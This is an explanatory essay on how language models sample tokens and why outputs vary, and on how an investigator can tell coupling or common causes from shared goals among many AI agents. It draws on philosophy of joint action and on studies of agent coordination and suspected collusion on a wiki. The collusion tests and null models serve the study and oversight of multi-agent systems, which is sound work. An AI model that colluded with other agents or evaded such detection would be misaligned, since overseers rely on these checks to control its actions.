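# Random sampling in language models and coordination among many agents: telling patterns from shared goals

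## One sampled output and a group of interacting agents

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece and then draws one at random, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. Companies now run many copies of such programs at once, and the copies often read one another's work through messages, shared files or a common forum. These groups can settle on one answer, divide a job among themselves or keep prices high. Such results sometimes come from a shared goal, but they don't prove one. Copies of one program with the same task will resemble each other without any contact, and copies that react to each other can fall into an orderly pattern that none of them pursues.

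### From scores to a drawn token

The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, or punctuation. In the mathematical review *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, Krishnamurthy (2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The next token depends on the context, which is all the text the model has received or written so far, up to some maximum length. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterward. Two copies of a model therefore start out identical, and almost any difference between their outputs comes from their contexts or from the random draws.

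Given a context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Write zᵢ for the score of token i. The following formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to one. The user or developer chooses the temperature, T. The ratio of the probabilities of tokens i and j is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), so T determines how much a difference in score matters. A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as probable at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5, and 1.6 times at T = 2.

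Krishnamurthy's illustration has the context "The dog chased" and a toy vocabulary of three words. With the scores rounded to 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives:

| Word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| ball | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| car | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The model then samples one word according to these probabilities. At T = 1, about one run in eleven continues with "car", even though the model ranks that word last. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so by convention the program always takes the most probable token. Outputs still vary in practice because of computer arithmetic effects that Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces to the changing load on the servers.

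Small chances of drawing a less likely token add up over a long text. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of a hundred steps, the chance of drawing it every time is 0.9 to the power of 100, or roughly one in 38,000.

### One thread, one run, one agent

After each draw, the program appends the new token to the context and computes new scores. The probability of a whole text is therefore the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on (*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, 2026). An early draw affects everything after it. If the text says the dog chased a car, the next sentence will probably be about a road, and Krishnamurthy argues that a model has no strong tendency to return to the path it would otherwise have taken.

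Engineers call this arrangement single-threaded. In computing, a single-threaded program carries out one sequence of instructions in order. In a language model, the term means that one context grows by one token at a time, with each draw conditioning the next, even though the hardware does many calculations in parallel to produce each token. *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay by Cognition, a company that sells programming agents, recommended a "single-threaded linear agent" as the default design because helpers working in parallel had acted on conflicting assumptions that nobody had settled in advance. The company has since softened that advice. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes products in which several agents contribute to a task but only one thread writes.

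A run is one execution of a model from a starting context to its end. An agent is a language model in a loop: it acts, sees the result and acts again. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a very simple form of this loop. Each agent received a short arithmetic task and a storage area for notes. At every step the model returned one operation: list the names of the stored notes, read a note, write a note or submit an answer. The surrounding software carried out the operation and added the result to that agent's context, and the model took its next step from there, up to a limit of twenty steps. An agent's context held its instructions and the record of its own steps, but never another agent's steps.

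Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists only three things that distinguish one agent from another: the context, the underlying model, and the scaffolding (the software that carries out the model's actions). When two agents share all three, random sampling is nearly the only thing that can make them behave differently.

### Separate runs and coupled agents

Suppose that someone sends a prompt c to the same model twice, and that neither run can see the other. Call the outputs x₁ and x₂. Their joint probability is a simple product:

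p(x₁, x₂ | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c)

The vertical bar means "given". A person who knows the prompt and the model's probabilities learns nothing more about the second output by seeing the first.

Runs that are independent in this sense can still agree. Using the table above at T = 1, the chance that two separate runs draw the same word is 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 0.51. It rises to 0.77 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.39 at T = 2. So in this example, two runs with no contact will match more than half the time at a temperature of 1 or lower, because both draw from the same lopsided distribution.

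Now let the second agent read the first agent's output before it writes. The first output has become part of the second agent's context, and the formula changes:

p(x₁, x₂ | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁)

If the first agent's output affects the second agent's probabilities, the joint probability is no longer the product for separate runs. If reading "cat" raises the second agent's probability of writing "cat" from 0.665 to 0.90, the chance that both write it rises from 0.44 to 0.60. Coupling, the influence of one agent's output on another's context, can also make agents' outputs less alike. An agent that reads "I am checking the first file" may become more likely to open the second. When agents take turns for many rounds, each output becomes part of the context for later ones, so a small chance difference in an early draw can spread through the group.

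Each agent samples from its own probabilities, and nothing links its random numbers to another agent's. Agents influence one another only through the text in their contexts. As Krishnamurthy notes, even the user's prompt has no special status there once writing has started; it is just the beginning of the sequence.

Anthropic has used both arrangements to look for security flaws in software. In one, each agent worked alone on a separate piece of code. In the other, 45 agents received the same prompt and could read each other's posts on a forum. The product formula holds for the lone agents if it accounts for their different assignments, but it stops holding for the 45 agents as soon as a post changes what another agent does next.

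### Correlation without contact

The product formula holds for someone who knows the prompt, but it can fail for an outsider who sees only the outputs. Suppose a person tosses a coin to decide whether to send both runs an unfinished sentence about a driver or one about a dog. The model continues with "car" 90 per cent of the time for the driver sentence and 10 per cent for the dog sentence. Over many tosses each run writes "car" half the time, so an outsider who assumed the runs were unrelated would expect both to write it 25 per cent of the time. In fact both write it 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41 per cent of the time. After seeing "car" from one run, the outsider can predict "car" from the other with 82 per cent confidence. The runs have no contact, and for either sentence their outputs are exactly independent.

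The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic statement of this structure in a 1956 book. According to his principle, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), when two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or an earlier factor causes both. In the simplest case, taking that factor into account makes the correlation disappear; Reichenbach said that the factor "screens off" one event from the other. His example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. With the encyclopedia's illustrative probabilities, both are ill on 7.3 per cent of nights, compared with 2.9 per cent if their illnesses were unrelated.

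In the encyclopedia's example, the probability of bad food on a particular night when both actors are ill is about 0.88, so a pattern over many nights is better evidence of a common cause than any one coincidence. The same applies to agents. According to the encyclopedia, events can also have several common causes, and accounting for one leaves whatever correlation the others produce. Agents from the same developer share weights as well as a prompt, so even if an investigator compares only agents with identical prompts, those built on one model may still agree with each other more than with those built on another.

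### Three explanations of a joint pattern

If thirty people in a square open umbrellas within a minute, they may be responding to a common cause, such as rain. In that case, each person felt the drops and would have done the same alone.

Or perhaps the drizzle is too light for most people to notice. A few people open umbrellas, the people nearby see them and open theirs, and through this coupling umbrellas spread across the square. Each person still only wants to stay dry, and nobody cares whether the whole square fills with umbrellas.

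These thirty people might also be trying to keep the rain off a piano. They hold their umbrellas edge to edge, and when one person's arm tires and a gap opens, the neighbours shift to close it. They have a shared goal, meaning an outcome that several agents each pursue as the group's, adjusting to and supporting each other to reach it. Philosophers disagree about exactly what a shared goal requires. A photograph might look much the same in all three cases. The differences show up when something changes, for instance when the rain stops, a wall blocks the view, or one umbrella goes missing.

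The explanations can combine, and a shared goal usually needs at least one of the other two. The people around the piano must have got their aim from an organiser who instructed them all or by talking to each other, and they need to see the gaps to close them. Reichenbach's list of causes accordingly has no separate entry for goals. Evidence of common instructions or contact therefore doesn't count against a shared goal, but it doesn't establish one either.

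Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment has this mixture. The researchers ran four agents at a time and gave two of them complementary halves of one calculation. In one trial, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and another the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums without knowing the other's number. The instructions described the storage area as a place for the agent's own intermediate results and never mentioned other agents, but all four agents shared it. The two agents stored their sums, 34 and 39. Each then looked again, found an entry it had not written, and submitted the correct product, 1326.

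The agents needed contact to succeed. When the researchers gave each agent a private storage area and left its instructions unchanged, the number of trials in which both agents succeeded fell from 49 of 50 to none, and in a second, independently written version of the experiment from 47 of 50 to none. A common cause also helped. The task texts gave the two sums short names, and the agents used those names for their notes, so each could recognise the half it lacked. The wording of an ordinary instruction mattered too. With one OpenAI model, deleting the request to check the workspace again before submitting reduced the number of trials in which any agent read another's note from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50.

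An agent reading another's stored result does not show that the two were helping each other. Each agent had its own assignment, and it might store a partial result because it expected to need it later. Abrahamsson and colleagues say that their counts record information passing from one agent to another and do not show that any agent wrote a note for another to read. The counts also include a case from the same trial in which an agent rejected what it read. Two other agents, with unrelated problems, had both stored a result under the name "eighth_term". One of them read the other's 77, dismissed it as wrong and submitted its own answer, 52.

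### What would happen without coordination

Often an investigator has only a log and cannot rerun the events with private storage. The investigator then usually turns to a null model, which is a calculation or simulation of what would be seen without the suspected coordination. For the umbrellas, one could record how quickly people standing alone open theirs in similar rain, then work out how many would open in the same minute if thirty such people stood in one square. The 0.51 computed earlier also comes from a null model. Two agents with the probabilities in that table would agree about half the time at T = 1 without any coordination, so agreement nine times in ten would need another explanation.

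A null model has to remove the suspected link and keep everything else. One common method is to shuffle real data. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) studies agents that guess numbers as a group, and one of its tests swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps each round's guesses but removes any stable role that a particular agent had.

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, shows how easily such a test goes wrong. The preprint analyses the public log of a small German wiki on which, in mid-2026, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI models had left messages for each other. Murtuza took pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours and found that 88.55 per cent of the pairs came from two different agents. That figure does not by itself indicate joint activity, because the sample contained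 606 agents, and with so many, almost any two edits picked at random will have different authors. When Murtuza shuffled the agents' names among the edits, the share of mixed pairs was even higher. Compared with chance, the log contained more cases of a single agent making several edits in a row to the same page.

An earlier version of the analysis had found "significant" coordination. Murtuza had mistakenly kept only pairs with different authors before running the test, so all 2,286,667 pairs were mixed and no shuffle could produce more mixed pairs. He noticed the error because the number of mixed pairs equaled the total number of pairs.

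The agents on the wiki may have paid attention to each other despite the corrected result. Murtuza also searched the text of the edits for the vocabulary that the agents used to pass on information, and found it in 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the log. The test compares the timing and authorship of edits, so it cannot detect information in their text. Murtuza adds that with 606 agents, the test would also have had trouble detecting moderate coordination.

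## What would count as a shared goal

Even a perfect null model could show only that agents were coordinating, not that they shared a goal. In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, John Searle (1990) imagined people scattered around a park who all run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. He then imagined the same people making the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. The people running from the rain each want to stay dry and would run whatever the others did, while the dancers are doing something together. Because the movements are identical, Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, concludes that the difference must lie in the people's intentions, and perhaps in their other attitudes. Philosophers disagree about what that difference is.

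### The business graduates

Searle's best-known example is a class of business students who have learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, according to which people help humanity by pursuing their own interests. Each graduate sets out to help humanity by getting rich and knows that the others intend the same. Tieffenbach (2013) points out in *Invisible-hand explanations* that they have the same ultimate goal and know it, yet are not acting together. In a second version, the graduates meet and make a pact to help humanity together, with each pursuing his own interests as his part of the plan. Their careers might look the same as before, but Searle would now say they have a collective intention. He concluded that such an intention is "primitive", meaning that no set of individual intentions adds up to it.

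He made the same point with two cooks who both want a hollandaise sauce. One pours while the other stirs. Ludwig explains that if each is only taking advantage of what the other happens to be doing, they are not making the sauce together. An agent is in a similar position when it finishes another agent's half-written file because its own task needs the file.

The main objection is that Searle put the collective intention entirely inside each person's head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, someone who hallucinated a helper could have the intention "we are pushing the car" with nobody else there. Searle accepted this because he thought a person's intentions can't depend on whether the person is right about the surroundings. He may be right about individual minds, but his reply doesn't explain how several people's intentions must fit together. It also gives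 an observer little to look for. If the graduates' pact made any visible difference, it would probably be in how they treated each other, for instance whether they consulted each other before changing plans or covered for a member who failed.

### Plans that fit together

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Michael Bratman tries to build shared intention out of ordinary individual plans. He describes two people who are going to Boston. Each intends that they travel together, and intends this to happen partly through the other's own intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car. Each also intends that their detailed plans will mesh and that they will respond to one another along the way. Plans to paint the same house green all over and purple all over, for example, don't mesh. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, and all of this is out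 in the open between them.

These conditions give each traveller a reason to help the other. If one can't manage the luggage, the other has a reason to carry some of it, because she intends that both of them get to Boston. Strangers on a crowded pavement also respond to each other constantly, but only to avoid colliding, so they don't have this reason to carry each other's bags.

One objection is that a person cannot intend what two people will do, because she does not decide the other's part. Bratman replies that if each will continue as long as the other does, each can be confident that her own persistence will lead to the joint trip. Another objection is that few people have such complicated thoughts while walking to an airport. He answers that the intentions may be implicit, as a readiness to track and support what the other person is doing. He also claims only that his conditions are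 sufficient, and allows that some other psychological mechanism could serve the same function. This makes his account easier than Searle's to apply to software, because an investigator can look for a readiness to mesh plans, respond and help without first deciding what a model's inner states are.

### Commitments and rebukes

Margaret Gilbert thinks that a shared goal also involves obligations between the parties. In *Walking Together* (Gilbert, 1990), Jack and Sue are walking side by side, each wanting this to continue and knowing that the other does too. If Jack pulls ahead, he is acting against his own wishes, but Sue has no standing to rebuke him, even if they have told each other their goals. If Jack has asked to join her and Sue has said yes, he owes it to her to slow down, and she may rebuke him if he doesn't.

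In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Gilbert defines a collective goal as one that the parties are jointly committed to endorse "as a body". Roughly, this means that their combined actions should resemble those of a single person with that goal. Normally, no party can cancel this joint commitment alone.

Many philosophers find this too strong, since people often seem free to leave a joint activity. Gilbert replies that the parties can have an understanding from the start that either may leave. For example, two acquaintances who meet on Fifth Avenue may be walking together only for as long as it suits them both, so either can stop without asking.

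Gilbert objects that one of Bratman's travellers may simply change their mind. In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, she imagines a buyer choosing between two firms that make humanlike creatures to carry tables and play string quartets. The buyer rejects the creatures built to Bratman's design because nothing would stop one of them from quitting whenever it felt like it. But Bratman argues that musicians who deny having any obligations to each other can still play a quartet, because their intentions and skills are enough to explain how they keep together.

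Bratman's account is better than Gilbert's for explaining behaviour. Gilbert describes two people, Marta and José, who have agreed to walk to the bank while each secretly plans to sabotage the walk. On her account, getting to the bank is still their collective goal. That goal may explain why each could complain about the other, but it would be a poor basis for predicting that they will arrive. Agents can likewise write "agreed" to each other, which records a commitment but doesn't establish what either will do when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Competition law's tests of agreement between sellers serve a different purpose.

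### Order without a joint plan

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains how people can keep to a common pattern with much less than this. In one of his examples, the telephone company in a small town cuts off local calls after three minutes. Both callers want to resume the conversation, and it doesn't matter who rings back as long as only one does. If people have noticed that the original caller usually rings back, each expects this to happen again and does best by following the pattern. The practice can last for years even though nobody planned or proposed it.

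On Lewis's account, a convention requires roughly aligned interests. Almost everyone prefers to conform if almost everyone else does, and would have preferred a different practice if the others had followed that one. All of this must be common knowledge. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as the speakers of an isolated language might. A defender of Lewis can relax the knowledge requirement and keep the preferences and expectations, which make the practice stable.

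The callers want the same conversation to continue, but the town's convention does not require a goal shared by all its residents. Residents only have to follow the practice in their own calls, and nobody has to help two strangers reconnect. Tieffenbach gives a larger example from John Millar, an eighteenth-century Scottish writer, who argued that slavery ended when owners found paid workers cheaper than coerced ones. In Millar's account, the owners made similar choices without coordinating them, and they did not share the goal of ending slavery. Tieffenbach also argues that people can even intend to bring about such an outcome without acting jointly, as long as they see it as the sum of their separate actions.

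### "My task" and "our tasks"

Agents share a goal, then, only if each one supports the others' efforts as well as making its own, like the people around the piano. Having the same aim and knowing that the others have it too is not enough. This is close to Bratman's account without the claims about human psychology.

Suppose several agents each translate one chapter of a manual, and a reviewer passes or fails each chapter. The agents have parallel goals if each wants its own chapter to pass, and a shared goal if they work together to get every chapter passed. One agent has time to improve one more chapter. Its own chapter has a 90 per cent chance of passing, which more work would raise to 92. A colleague's chapter has a 40 per cent chance, which the same work would raise to 80. All the other chapters have already passed, and the two remaining results are independent.

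| Use of the remaining time | Own chapter passes | Whole manual passes |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Improve own chapter | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Improve colleague's chapter | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Suppose an agent writing one chapter of a manual can either polish that chapter, for a gain of two percentage points, or help a colleague, which would double the manual's chance of passing. An agent that cares only about its own chapter will polish it, while one that wants the manual to pass will help the colleague. The two agents might have behaved identically before this choice came up.

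Identical weights don't establish whether agents share a goal or only have parallel ones, because "my chapter" refers to a different chapter in each agent's context. Two copies of a chess program also have identical weights, but when they play each other, each is trying to win a game that the other must then lose. Identical weights don't guarantee even parallel goals, because an agent's goal depends partly on its instructions and on what it has read during the run.

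Instructions can remove the ambiguity by specifying one outcome for every copy, such as "the manual passes review". The copies then aim at the same result, but they may still act like Searle's opportunistic cooks, using whatever the others produce without supporting them.

### Attributing a goal to a program

An investigator can attribute goals to language models without settling the disputed question of whether they have intentions in the human sense. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). The investigator treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should want and believe given its situation, and predicts that it will do what serves those wants. People routinely predict a chess computer's moves this way. The method would be uninformative if it worked equally well for everything, and Dennett considered a lectern that "wants" to stay where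 it is. The prediction that it will stay there comes true, but anyone could have made it without mentioning wants.

Some philosophers think this leaves out what matters most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a mind has a point of view and, if sophisticated enough, can have commitments and obligations. They may well be right about minds, but a goal in Dennett's thinner sense is enough to predict what a group of agents will do next.

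Someone can predict an agent's behaviour well and still be wrong about its goal. An agent that always edits the glossary might be trying to help its colleagues, or it might edit glossaries whatever the result. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition that separates these cases. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. One of the paper's examples is a mouse that moves toward cheese. If the cheese is likely to be on the other side, the mouse goes the other way, which is evidence that it was moving to get the cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It measures how much better assuming a particular goal predicts a system's choices than assuming the system chooses at random.

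A language model can usually respond to changed consequences only if they appear in its context, because its weights no longer change. It may also continue a behaviour that was rewarded in training after the reward is gone. A lack of response to a change is therefore weaker evidence against a goal than a response in the expected direction is for one.

### Five tests

For a group, the investigator needs to change something that matters to the joint outcome and watch how the members respond. The table lists five such changes for the translators. "Coupling alone" means the agents react to each other's text while each aims only to translate its own chapter.

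| Test | Expected from coupling alone | Expected from a shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the channel | The pattern fades and agents continue with their own chapters | Agents seek another way to coordinate, or keep to a division of work already settled |
| Change the payoff | Behaviour follows each agent's own result | Behaviour also follows the result for the manual |
| Block one member | The missing chapter stays missing | Other agents take it over |
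| Look for costs borne for others | Agents help when it also benefits them | Agents give up part of their own result to help |
| Replace a partner by a copy with another goal | Agents use its text as before, unless their own chapters suffer | Agents check its work, correct it or work around it |

Removing the channel is most useful for finding common causes. If the translators choose the same terms without contact, contact isn't needed to explain the match. If the match disappears, contact was necessary, but that would be true with or without a shared goal. The private-storage trials in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment have this limitation. Agents' behavior after losing contact is more informative, although an agent may look for a new channel only because its own task requires the missing information. A team that settled its plan beforehand can also continue without communicating and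 be mistaken for a set of unrelated runs.

A test that changes the payoff has to hold each agent's own result fixed and vary only what happens to the manual, because rewarding everyone for the group's success gives even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. For example, the instructions could say either that the publisher will print every chapter that passes or that it will print nothing unless all of them pass, with each agent's score unchanged. Adding a sentence like this may itself affect the model's output, whatever it says, so a comparison prompt should include one of similar length and tone that doesn't change the consequences.

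When one member is blocked, an agent following the simple rule "take the next unfinished chapter" will fill the gap, which looks like support but requires no regard for the manual as a whole. Statistical measures of synergy, which detect information that several agents' actions carry only jointly, can't distinguish such a rule from mutual support either. A better test creates a problem the rule doesn't cover, such as damage to a glossary that nobody is assigned to maintain. If nobody repairs it, the agents may lack a shared goal, or they may not have noticed the damage or had permission to fix it.

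The most direct evidence against purely parallel goals is an agent that gives up progress on its own task to help another, as the translator with time for one more improvement illustrates. But developers train language models to be helpful, and a model might make the same sacrifice for anyone who asked. To test this, the investigator can send an identical request from an agent outside the project and see whether it gets less help. An agent may also expect a favour in return, so the evidence is clearest when the two will never interact again. The help must also set back the agent's own task, which spending extra tokens may not do, even if it seems expensive to the person paying for them.

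Replacing a partner with a copy keeps the weights the same and changes only the goal. If the copy is told to make the manual as short as possible, even if that makes it less accurate, its text will soon differ from the old partner's, and other agents may respond to the different text through coupling alone. A better test keeps the visible work identical at first and adds a note disclosing the new goal. If the others then begin checking chapters that don't affect their own, they are responding to the partner's goal. Gilbert looks for a rebuke, but models learn from human writing, in which people often scold unreliable partners, so a rebuke without any change in the work would be weak evidence.

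An investigator who has only a log must look for accidents that resemble these tests. An agent crashing is like blocking a member of the group, and a message board outage is like removing a channel. But such accidents are not random. A board may go down because the agents are unusually busy, and a group that busy may already be behaving differently before the outage.

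## One prompt sent a thousand times

Before judging whether two agents differ for a reason, an investigator has to know how much one model's outputs vary when the prompt stays the same. The simplest way to measure this is to send the same prompt many times, in separate runs with no contact, and compare the outputs. The results depend on the model, the sampling settings and the computers that run the model.

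### Cutting off unlikely tokens

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains thousands that would make no sense as the next word. Each has a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to spoil a long text, so most programs discard the least probable tokens before each draw. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the common rules for doing this. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

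In the earlier dog example, at a temperature of 1, the probabilities were 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "ball" and 0.09 for "car". Top-k with k = 2 removes "car", and so does top-p with p = 0.9, because the first two words cover 0.91. Under either rule, no run would continue with "car". Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps it, because 0.09 is more than a tenth of 0.67.

A cutoff can therefore make separate runs all choose the same word even when the model gives other words some probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". With p set to 0.95, every run continues with "is", although "was" would also be correct English. In 2025, Anthropic lowered its default p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, according to its *Release Notes*.

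Users often can't choose the sampling settings. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. The results of sending such a model a thousand prompts therefore reflect both the model and the company's settings.

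### What a seed fixes

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence. To draw a word in the example, the program could take the next number between 0 and 1 and write "cat" if it is below 0.665, "ball" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "car" if it is higher. With the same seed, the same prompt should therefore produce the same text, even at a high temperature. Two copies with the same seed and context would also match, so a shared seed is another common cause for an investigator to rule out.

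But the seed fixes only the random numbers. If the next number is 0.6651 and the boundary for "cat" moves from 0.6652 to 0.6650, the word changes to "ball". OpenAI therefore promises only a "best effort" for its seed setting and says that outputs with matching settings will mostly be identical. Microsoft warns in its documentation that longer outputs are generally less repeatable.

### How small differences add up

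Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at every step, instead of the 0.9 used earlier, a run would have only about a 0.0066 chance of producing it at all 500 steps. Half of all runs would have produced a different token at least once within the first 69 tokens.

In real text, the probabilities are less even. Many tokens are nearly certain, such as the second half of a long word, and a few are open choices. If 490 steps are certain and the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 at each of the other ten, the chance of following the whole path is 0.6 to the power of 10, again about 0.006. Nearly every word can therefore be almost certain, and the model will still rarely write the same page twice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports tests in which almost every run at a temperature of 0.7 gave a new answer.

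The same tests also found distinct outputs at a temperature of zero, where there is no random draw and every run should give the same output. They occurred in about 24 per cent of runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this variation and traced its cause. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They set the temperature to zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time.

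The 1,000 completions included 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so two completions picked at random would match in full less than 8 per cent of the time. Yet all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. From the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Only 8 completions diverged from the rest at that point, so most of the variety must have come from later differences.

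The 8 in 1,000 reflects how often conditions on the server changed the model's choice, not the model's probability of writing "New York City". At a temperature of zero, the model could give that continuation a probability of 49 per cent and it would still never appear if the arithmetic were exactly the same each time.

### From rounding to a different word

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 at every step and ends with 1000. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and rounds the total of 1008 to 1010. The exact answer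 is 1012.

The order changes because a server groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together, and requests join and leave the batch between tokens. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two processors and rows of four numbers to add. If there is only one row, the software splits it to keep both processors busy. Each adds one pair, and the software combines the two results. If there are four rows, each processor can take whole rows and add each from left to right. With the numbers above, a request would get 1010 if it were alone on the server and 1000 if it were batched with three others.

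Real computers keep more digits, so the discrepancies are far smaller. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that they are larger in 16-bit number formats than in the 32-bit one. The discrepancies usually don't matter, because the leading token is well ahead. But if two tokens' scores differ by 0.001 and the new rounding raises the lower one by 0.002, their order reverses. The program then takes the other token, and the model continues a different text from that point on.

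In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observed this when they ran 350 requests with 512-token outputs on Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then on a server with several requests arriving every second. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

### Why processor timing is mostly not to blame

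Many people had instead attributed the variation to the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. The processor does thousands of additions in parallel, and if it added each result to a total as soon as it was ready, the order would depend on which part of the chip finished first. Programs can do this with an operation called an atomic add, and those that do may give different results on identical input.

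Thinking Machines Lab found that this explanation is right about rounding but wrong about timing. The computation that produces a language model's next token typically contains no atomic adds, because programmers have found equally fast methods that combine the partial results in a set order. The researchers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same numbers each time. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore return the same answers. A user can still get different answers to the same prompt because the batches change with the number of other people using the service. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) agree in *God Does Not Play Dice* that atomic adds are uncommon in this part of the work, and note that changing the hardware or software can also alter the numbers.

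Agents on one server can thus affect each other's outputs without communicating. This is not coupling in the sense used here, because no agent's text enters another's context. The number of requests in a batch affects the rounding, though Gond and colleagues note that the contents of the other requests do not. Because requests in the same batch share that number, it could push several runs the same way at a near-tie. An investigator who finds a cluster of matching answers at a temperature of zero should check whether the server processed them together.

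### The fix and its cost

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which the order could change, and when it repeated the experiment, all 1,000 completions were identical.

A fixed order is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model on one graphics processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one of the three operations.

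Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the method, but later work found that it can slow a busy server. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together at 931 tokens per second. When one of them required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative lets the server generate tokens at full speed, then recomputes recent tokens in batches of a fixed size and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. For more than half of the requests, the server never had to go back.

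Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 per cent with the fixed-order method. Their own system processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch with dummy entries to a constant size so that the standard software always adds in the same order. It also ties the random numbers to the request, so they stay the same if the request moves to another place in the batch. The system's throughput was 15 to 324 per cent higher than that of the fixed-order method. The guarantee holds only for the same hardware and software, so an investigator who replays an agent's run a year later may still get a different result.

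The problem may also return as AI agents write more of the underlying code. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published agent-written programs of this type and found 19 whose results changed with the batch. Developers normally test such programs for speed and for answers within a small margin of error, and a program with this fault can pass both tests.

### Small forks in long tasks

A different wording for Feynman's birthplace is harmless, and the variation between responses is often just as superficial. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of a program at a temperature of zero. All were correct, and they differed in details such as variable names and comments.

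An agent acts on what it writes, so a small difference in its text can change what it sees next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents fixing real software bugs. They repeated a 500-task test ten times for each combination of model, software and temperature, and the best and worst scores for the same combination were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread, though for one model it delayed the median first difference between two runs from the 5th token to the 56th.

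Two of these runs, both at a temperature of zero, had to change how a component of the web framework Django lists its pages. They were identical for 93 tokens. Then one run planned to search for the component, and the other planned to check the source code. The first searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The runs diverged before either had used a tool, so nothing in their environment could have caused the split. Both were trying to make the change the user had asked for.

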